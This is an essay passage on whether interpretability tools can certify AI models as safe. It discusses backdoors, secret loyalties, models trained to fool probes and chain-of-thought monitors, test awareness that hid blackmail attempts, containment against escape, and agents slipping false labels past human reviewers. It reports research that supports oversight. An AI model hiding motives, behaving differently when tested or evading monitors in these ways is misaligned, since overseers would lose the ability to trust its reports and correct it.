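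Nanda still wants companies to use interpretability as one of several safeguards. He values it as a source of "de-correlated signal", meaning that it may catch cases other methods miss. Passing several checks is much stronger evidence than passing one, if the checks fail independently. Suppose a developer runs five such checks, each of which catches half of the dangerous motives and wrongly flags 5% of innocent models. Starting from the same 10% chance of a dangerous motive, a model that passes all five has about a 0.4% chance of having one, compared with 5.5% after one check. However, about 23% of innocent models will fail at least one check.

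Using several checks helps much less if they share blind spots. If a fifth of dangerous motives are invisible to all five checks, and each check still catches half of the total, the chance that a model has a dangerous motive after passing all five is about 2.9%. A sixth similar check would hardly lower it. Two probes trained on the same examples probably share many blind spots. A behavioural test and a reading of the chain of thought can both fail if the model detects that it is being tested. A check on the activations may not fail for that reason, so it could be worth adding even if it is less accurate.

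In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda again argued for using several different checks. He said he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and didn't think anything else would either. By December 2025, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, his team had given up on fully understanding models and was concentrating on work it could test on current ones.

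### Behaviour that somebody hides on purpose

Nobody yet knows how well the tools work, and for some models there is also a mathematical limit on how well any tool could work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan-scoring model. The company plants a backdoor that guarantees approval if an application is changed slightly, for example by a few pence in the amount requested. It can then sell these changes to applicants.

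The bank's chances of finding the backdoor depend on its access to the model and on the type of model. If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The bank then cannot find, with any feasible amount of computing, even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. This holds as long as digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message, are secure.

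Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but only in two kinds of model. One uses a method called random Fourier features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen ReLU units. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as researchers widely believe. They show that full access to a network doesn't guarantee that an inspector can find what somebody has hidden in it. Neither proof covers a modern language model, so hidden behaviour in one may still be possible to find.

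Also, a backdoor may be a fixed response to a trigger rather than a motive, with no outcome that the model favours. But a motive that stayed inactive until some rare cue appeared would pose much the same problem for an inspector.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result for defenders when attackers can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker has to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. If the rule is too hard for the model to learn, the backdoor won't work. But if the model can learn it from the attacker's examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no working backdoor whose rule the defender couldn't learn.

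This result doesn't cover an attacker who can tamper with the weights directly or with the random numbers used in training, as happens in Goldwasser and colleagues' hardest cases. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Someone who has caught a few can use them to work out which other inputs would set it off, but an inspector who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has none. Kaneko therefore claims only that defenders can reconstruct a rule, not that they can detect whether one exists.

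### Training a model to pass the inspection

A company that finds an unwanted motive in a model will probably try to remove it by training the model until the detector stops flagging it. This can make the detector worthless. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a model penalised for writing in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat could learn to stop stating the intention while continuing to cheat.

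In another example from Smith and colleagues, a model summarised loan applications, and a second copy of the model used the summaries to decide on them. The researchers deliberately rewarded the first copy for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Training could have produced this habit without the model planning to deceive the monitor.

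Suppose the developer of the 1,000 models retrains every model that the test flags until it passes. Of the 90 flagged models that had the motive, 60 lose it and 30 learn to hide it. The retraining therefore reduces the number of models with a dangerous motive from 100 to 40, including the 10 that the test originally missed. But all 1,000 models now pass, so the test can no longer separate those 40 from the rest. A model that passes now has a 4% chance of having the motive, compared with 1.2% before the retraining.

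Goodfire, the interpretability company that published Cammarata's essay, disputes the idea that training against a probe always ruins the probe. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simple versions of this training fail because the model learns to fool the probe. In its own work on hallucinations (statements that a model makes up), Goodfire instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the scores as rewards. Goodfire says the method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training. Afterwards, the probe could still detect hallucinations, even in the trained model's activations.

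Because the probe reads the frozen copy's activations, the model in training can't satisfy it by rearranging its own. It can still learn to write text that makes the copy's activations look innocent. Goodfire's result suggests that this didn't happen much with hallucinations, though Goodfire sells this kind of work. Researchers can check hallucinations against facts, but nobody could check a hidden motive that way, so a developer might mistake a model that had learned to fool the probe for a success.

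Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. This is better than using one set for both, but a model that learns to hide something from the first set may also hide it from the second if the tools are similar. Some developers avoid the problem by keeping certain evidence out of training altogether, as Anthropic did with its features for Mythos Preview. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought.

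If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the cleanest inspection results, it is partly selecting for motives that the inspection can't detect, even if it doesn't mean to.

### Safety cases

Whether these limits matter depends on how a company wants to use a result that shows no sign of a dangerous motive. It could use the result in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

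On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the Hugging Face agents had learned some of their bad habits. The Indian Express reports that the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines cover only training. In them, OpenAI asks developers to avoid rewarding cheating, track whether models recognise tests, set limits on test recognition beyond which further progress is blocked, contain the models, and monitor them live.

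A safety case for training can argue that a model couldn't do much harm even if it had a dangerous motive, without proving that the motive is absent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) takes roughly this approach. Because the company can't yet fully rely on alignment, it trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of containment, and has its strongest models try to break out. Evidence of alignment still affects when training runs go ahead. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more of this evidence and tested its safeguards.

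A weak inspection is more useful when combined with evidence that containment works. If a model that passes inspection has a 5.5% chance of a dangerous motive, and containment would fail against 2% of models that tried to escape, the chance of an escape is about 0.1%. But this calculation assumes the two safeguards fail independently, and a model skilled enough to hide a motive may also be better than average at escaping.

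The argument from containment gets much weaker once models reach some level of ability. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model. Its developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform on tests and undermine monitoring. Such a developer needs either safeguards that work against a hostile model or good evidence that the model isn't hostile. Inspection could contribute to that evidence, but it isn't enough by itself if nobody knows how often it detects hostile models.

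### Secret loyalties

A government or company that buys an AI system may want a certificate that the system has no secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to favour some person, firm or state over the people it is supposed to serve. Certifying this requires showing that the motive is absent. This is the hardest case for inspection because a secret loyalty is installed deliberately, while an ordinary unwanted motive arises by accident. The installer can find out which tests the buyer will run, train the model until it passes them, and make the loyalty depend on circumstances that the tests don't include. The model organism that promoted the fictional Bird Labs only to business customers shows what such a loyalty might look like.

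The proofs about backdoors suggest that a buyer should examine both the finished weights and how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways for a supplier to prove that it carried out the agreed training correctly, including the choice of random numbers. They note that proving this takes the supplier considerably more work than the training alone. These methods also work much less well when the supplier designs the training, as AI companies do, than when it only provides computing power.

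Less formal controls can make a loyalty less likely in the first place. A developer can restrict who is able to change the training data and keep records that nobody can alter. If such controls cut the initial chance of a loyalty from 10% to 1%, finding nothing with a test that catches only half of cases lowers it to about 0.5%. Without the controls, finding nothing with a test that catches 90% still leaves a 1.2% chance. An honest certificate would describe both the controls and the tests, and say which kinds of loyalty the tests could have found.

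### Wide autonomy

A model with wide autonomy acts for long periods, with access to important systems and without a person approving each step. Containment then offers less protection, because the model needs that access to do its job. OpenAI says alignment and system-level controls become more important as models move from training into use. Amodei says the opacity of AI systems is one reason companies don't use them in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings, where even a few mistakes could be very harmful.

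A 1.2% chance of a dangerous motive might be tolerable in an agent that edits code in a sealed environment and has its work reviewed, but it would be hard to accept in one that runs a power grid. The risk also accumulates as developers replace their models. If ten successive models each have an independent 1.2% chance, the chance that at least one has a dangerous motive is about 11%. Deploying many copies of one model adds a further risk, because 1,000 copies have the same weights and would probably share the same motive, whereas a company wouldn't expect 1,000 employees to share one hidden agenda.

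A developer can rely less on inspection if it can still intervene. OpenAI says it can stop further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to do so. This helps if somebody notices the problem before the harm is done. For irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of some records or sending money abroad, the developer can require a person's approval even if the inspection found no problem.

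## Will interpretability keep pace with larger and faster-changing models?

Inspecting a model takes time, and developers keep replacing their models. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei described this problem as a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He hoped for a checkup, like an MRI scan, that would have a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems they found, and scan it again.

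He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. He also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If AI did progress that fast, the scan would arrive at least three years after those systems.

He supported limits on exporting AI chips to China, partly because a lead of one or two years would let democratic countries use some of that time for interpretability before they built the most powerful systems. He doubted that companies would slow down without compelling evidence of danger, because so much money is at stake. He thought that evidence would most likely come from interpretability, the same research that needs the delay.

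### The 2027 target

In the essay, Amodei also set Anthropic a nearer-term goal, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He didn't say what counts as a problem or how reliable the detection had to be.

By late 2026 the field was still well short of this. The best technique in AuditBench succeeded in 58% of audits, which is "most", but it used only the model's text, and no tool for reading internals did as well. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview included internal checks but missed the behaviours that later worried the company most. Interpretability tools did help explain particular faults, such as Opus 4.6's wrong answer to a geometry problem.

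A developer could measure its progress by listing every serious problem discovered in the year after a release, then counting how many its internal checks had flagged beforehand. If the checks had flagged 11 of 20 problems, the developer could claim to detect most of them, but it would still have missed nine. The list would also omit any problem that nobody noticed within the year.

### Four measures of pace

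Four measurements would help show whether interpretability is catching up: how often new models are released, how long a new method takes to reach an audit, how much compute an analysis takes compared with training the model, and how much of the model's behaviour the analysis explains.

The arrival of new models is the easiest change to count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

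This count may overstate the auditors' problem, because each new leader is now a smaller step ahead of the last. But companies also release models that never take the lead, and those need auditing too. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. The index is also rising faster. Epoch AI estimates that it rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

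The time between a method's publication and its use varies a lot. Anthropic published its first large set of sparse-autoencoder features in 2023 and compared features across Sonnet 4.5's training in 2025, about two years later. If each model led for seven weeks, about 15 could take the lead in that time. Anthropic adopted activation oracles faster. They appeared in 2025, and it used one early the next year to check its audit of Opus 4.6. In both cases Anthropic was examining its own model, whereas an outside auditor would have needed to get access first.

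The closest available figures on the time and money interpretability takes are for particular tasks. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers needed months to find the neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. By 2025, a person could work out an attribution graph for a short prompt in several hours. Goodfire now sells access to Silico, an AI agent that does interpretability research, for $1,000 a month. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, reports that this buys five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or about $23 to $46 per experiment. These jobs are too different to show how much the time or money needed for any one of them has fallen. Goodfire isn't making much money on individual subscriptions, so the price may not reflect the full cost.

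Training computation grows quickly with model size, which is a more general reason to expect some kinds of analysis to need less computation relative to training. Suppose a developer doubles both the number of layers in a standard model and their width. The number of neurons rises fourfold, and the number of weights rises eightfold because the weights in a layer grow with the square of its width. If the developer also uses eight times as much training text, to keep it in proportion to the weights, training takes 8 × 8 = 64 times as much computation.

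| What grows | Increase |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 4 times |
| Weights | 8 times |
| Pairs of neurons | about 16 times |
| Groups of three neurons | about 64 times |
| Groups of four neurons | about 256 times |
| Computation for training | 64 times |

Relative to training, labelling every neuron therefore takes one-sixteenth of the resources it did before, if each label takes the same amount. Examining every group of three neurons takes the same share as before, and examining every group of four takes four times as much. Whether analysis can keep up depends a good deal on whether Nanda is right that the important facts are about combinations. If investigators can follow the weights instead of searching through every combination, as Cammarata's work suggests, the resources they need still grow more slowly than those needed for training.

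The share of behaviour explained is the hardest to track, because researchers keep measuring different things. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the share would be at most about 3%. Attribution graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions reversed 73% of the repairable damage from disabling a neuron, and Cammarata estimated that 90% of neuron poles had one main function. These figures don't show progress from 3% to 90%, because they are shares of concepts, prompts, damage and neurons in different models. To establish a trend, researchers would need to apply one fixed test to each new model, as Epoch does for capability.

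### Why larger models might be easier to understand

Size could help by making a network's parts more specific. Cammarata found more specific neurons in his larger image networks, and these are easier to name accurately. Gurnee and colleagues' concept swaps also worked more often in the larger Claude models than in Haiku 4.5. Neither result is strong evidence, since the first is about image recognition and the swaps may have worked better only because larger models are better at two-step questions. It seems plausible that the parts get easier to name as models grow, but there are also more of them, and Amodei expects larger models to be more complicated overall.

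At least some methods have worked on large models. Balsam says that Goodfire has repeated its predictive data debugging technique on models as large as Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Researchers run planned training examples through a model they have already interpreted. If a concept they didn't mean to affect becomes active, they trace it to the examples responsible. The method relies on Balsam's view that later training mostly makes a model more likely to do things it could already do. If so, what the model represents as it reads an example helps to predict what the example will teach it. Removing the responsible examples and adjusting the rewards worked about equally well, and caused about the same amount of unintended damage.

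A Goodfire researcher also found a simple explanation for a large network's bad answer, tracing it to a single neuron. When a user asks whether somebody who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight, models consistently answer yes. The neuron's activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Amplifying it corrected the answer, and Goodfire found no side effects.

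The bigger hope is that AI will do the work. A person who spent one minute on each of the 3.3 million neuron poles in Qwen3-32B would need about 27 working years. A thousand AI agents working at the same speed around the clock would finish in just over two days, well within the seven weeks that a typical model stays in the lead.

Balsam thinks interpretability research suits AI agents because it involves repeatedly forming hypotheses and running experiments on a system too complicated for anyone to understand all at once. He wants Silico's users to feel as if they run a laboratory with a hundred graduate students. At a one-day event, Goodfire's staff used Silico to build classifiers for dangerous biology in protein models and to remove half the parameters from some models without reducing their performance. These accounts come from Goodfire, which sells Silico.

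Agents seem better at some parts of the work than others. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used described neurons well, and the researchers could score every description. Agents did much less well at building a better auditor for *Pando* and at following up clues in AuditBench. They therefore seem most useful for large amounts of similar work where each result can be scored. They seem less suited to finding a motive that nobody has thought of, which is neither repetitive nor easy to score, although better agents may close some of the gap.

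### Why faster change might leave the tools behind

Researchers fit probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles to one model's activations, and have to refit and retest them for the next model. If the new model also has a different architecture, some of the tools may need redesigning. A model with recurrent depth, for example, can do more reasoning before it has to output any text.

A greater change would be a model that keeps learning while people use it. Balsam says whether monitoring can ever be enough depends on the weights staying frozen. If they keep changing, a developer who measures a probe's error rate in the morning may be monitoring a somewhat different network by evening. Balsam thinks controlling the training process would then be the only option left.

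Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes further difficulties with newer systems. Classic methods explain a single pass through the network. An agent makes a separate pass for every token, picks each token partly at random, calls other programs, and reads their output, so the cause of a bad action may be spread over thousands of passes.

Networks also repair themselves when a part is removed, so experiments that remove a part can underestimate how much it mattered. Suppose a part contributes 3 points to an answer's score. When researchers remove it, a later part that normally contributes nothing adds 2 points. The score falls by only 1, and the researchers conclude that the first part mattered a third as much as it did.

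Newer models are also better at recognising tests. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. It rose to roughly 8% after researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's internal activations. The more capable model had made the old tests uninformative, and this change to its internals partly restored their usefulness. The direction came from one pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than anything from sparse autoencoders. Choosing it was difficult, because several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without increasing its blackmail attempts. An auditor who had tried only one of those might have believed that the 0% was real.

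### Concepts without names

A more capable model might use concepts that people have no words for. Researchers at Goodfire think this risk is smaller than many people expect, because models keep learning structures that scientists already know. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, learned to represent the tree of life, and models trained on chemical data recovered the periodic table. Balsam says that almost every language model, without being trained to, arranges emotions on a wheel by how pleasant and how intense they are, as some psychologists do.

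Researchers could recognise the tree of life in these results because biologists had already drawn it. They would find it much harder to notice an equally orderly structure that no science had described. A list of recognised structures therefore can't show what share of a model's concepts people would recognise.

Researchers are also still revising their idea of how networks represent concepts. Sparse autoencoders assume that each concept is a single direction. Balsam now prefers to think of small groups of directions whose shape carries meaning. Days of the week, for example, lie around a circle. This explains why steering in a straight line can produce nonsense. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, where there is no day. Steering around the curve passes through Tuesday, Wednesday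 and Thursday instead, and Goodfire has found that it works far better. Its newer tools look for these groups of directions without assuming what they represent. This is an improvement, but it also means that some earlier maps of features had split single concepts into pieces.

### Checking the work of AI researchers

If AI agents do most of the analysis, people have to decide when to believe them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI-written research could overwhelm human overseers long before its difficulty does. It cites a statement from scientists at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper argues that approval is meaningless if the person who gives it doesn't understand the work. Overseers who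 depend on AI could also become worse at overseeing it. In an experiment the paper cites, using AI weakened people's ability to understand concepts, read code and find bugs, without saving much time on average.

Goodfire aims to offer between ten and twenty Silico experiments a week for the same subscription. If a researcher needs half a day to check each one properly, ten would fill a working week, so a single user could soon have more results than they can check.

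More experiments also mean more conflicting results. Cameron Berg, an early Silico user, found that models apparently couldn't tell whether somebody had injected a concept into their activations, but could accurately say which concept it was. Lederman and Mahowald had found nearly the opposite, that models often noticed an injection but couldn't identify the concept. The two experiments may have differed in some important way, but a person or another agent has to find out how.

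Deliberate errors would be harder to find than accidental ones. Suppose an AI system labels all 3.3 million poles and gives false labels to 100 of them, and people recheck a random 1%. They have about a 63% chance of checking at least one false label (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With only 10 false labels, the chance is under 10%. Rechecking that 1% would take about 550 hours at one minute per label. Tests that use a neuron's label to predict its behaviour would catch many false labels, as long as the system that wrote the labels doesn't also run the tests.

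### What should the field aim for?

People who broadly accept these difficulties still disagree about what researchers should do. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that trying to explain models in terms of neurons and circuits is a mistake in principle. They note that weather forecasters don't trace every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a person's choices neuron by neuron. They also argue that if a paragraph could capture what an advanced model's terabytes of weights do, the model could have been vastly smaller. Any short explanation therefore has to leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

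The argument is convincing for explanations of a whole model, but less so for explanations of one decision. The drink-driving answer, for example, had a short explanation even though the network was huge. An incomplete explanation can also still be useful, since an investigator may only need to tell two possible motives apart.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. They describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which a neuron seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset, where it responded to quite different sentences. The circuit in Chinchilla worked less well when researchers slightly changed the format of the task. They think the field's returns after more than a decade have been "roughly nonexistent".

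They would rather work from the top down, using patterns that span many neurons to detect and change traits such as honesty. The later Sonnet 4.5 experiment fits this approach well, because it used one direction across the network and nobody understood the circuits behind it. The best-known success in an audit is therefore evidence for looking inside models, but not for the detailed understanding they oppose pursuing.

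Critics who want interpretability's funding to depend on its record ought to change their minds if that record improves. The field would need explanations that are built from small parts, hold up on new data, predict unusual cases in large models, and make those models safer in ways that simpler methods can't. Recent work on neurons has made some progress on new data, but in practical tasks it has mostly matched or fallen short of trained classifiers and steering.

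Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a milder conclusion. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, summarised his view as that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". The team now starts from a practical goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested, and chooses a task on a current model that should measure progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first and develops complicated ones only if those fail.

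This came partly from the team's disappointment with its own work. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and made them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. But nobody knew how much a given reconstruction error mattered in practice. The researchers learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent, where the features did worse than the team had predicted.

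One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that planning for impact drives people away from important discoveries, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The Google DeepMind team's leading example gives the objection some support. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment began because Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The team accepts that this works for his group, which has good judgement and is among the first to examine each new model, but doubts that it would work for most researchers.

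The DeepMind team is fairly clear that it would welcome a complicated method that verifiably did better on important tasks, whatever theory it came from, and that this would prove it wrong about ambitious methods. Its own programme could also fail if the tasks turn out to be poor substitutes for the goal. For example, a lie detector might recognise only written plans to lie. The team would also have reason to reconsider if methods chosen on today's models repeatedly stopped working on later ones.

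Goodfire still thinks people can understand the most advanced models and design them deliberately. Its essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that biologists have made great progress with systems they can observe only imperfectly, while interpretability researchers can record every number in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. The field is also small. Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people were working on interpretability full time in 2025, although Wiblin speaks of hundreds in the field. Goodfire admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained.

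Goodfire wants to repair models as well as read them, but it has got much further with reading. Balsam compares a network to an old program whose modules communicate when they shouldn't and fail to when they should. Researchers have become good at reading the program, he says, but nobody knows how to reorganise it. He calls steering "cheating" as a solution, because it proves that a mechanism matters but doesn't make the mechanism work properly. Goodfire's optimism would look mistaken if the share of behaviour explained stopped rising despite many more agents and much more computing power, or if repairs kept damaging unrelated abilities. Balsam isn't confident that there is enough time. Ideally, he says, companies would build perhaps one more generation of models and then pause for a while.

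Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a way to use explanations of a model's behavior to correct it. An expert in some field, who needn't know how AI works, would ask why a model behaves as it does, get an explanation in that field's terms, and order a correction. Before making the change, the system would predict its side effects. This is still only a plan, but it includes a test that any of these camps could use. If the predicted side effects regularly failed to match the real ones, the explanations would not be good enough to act on.
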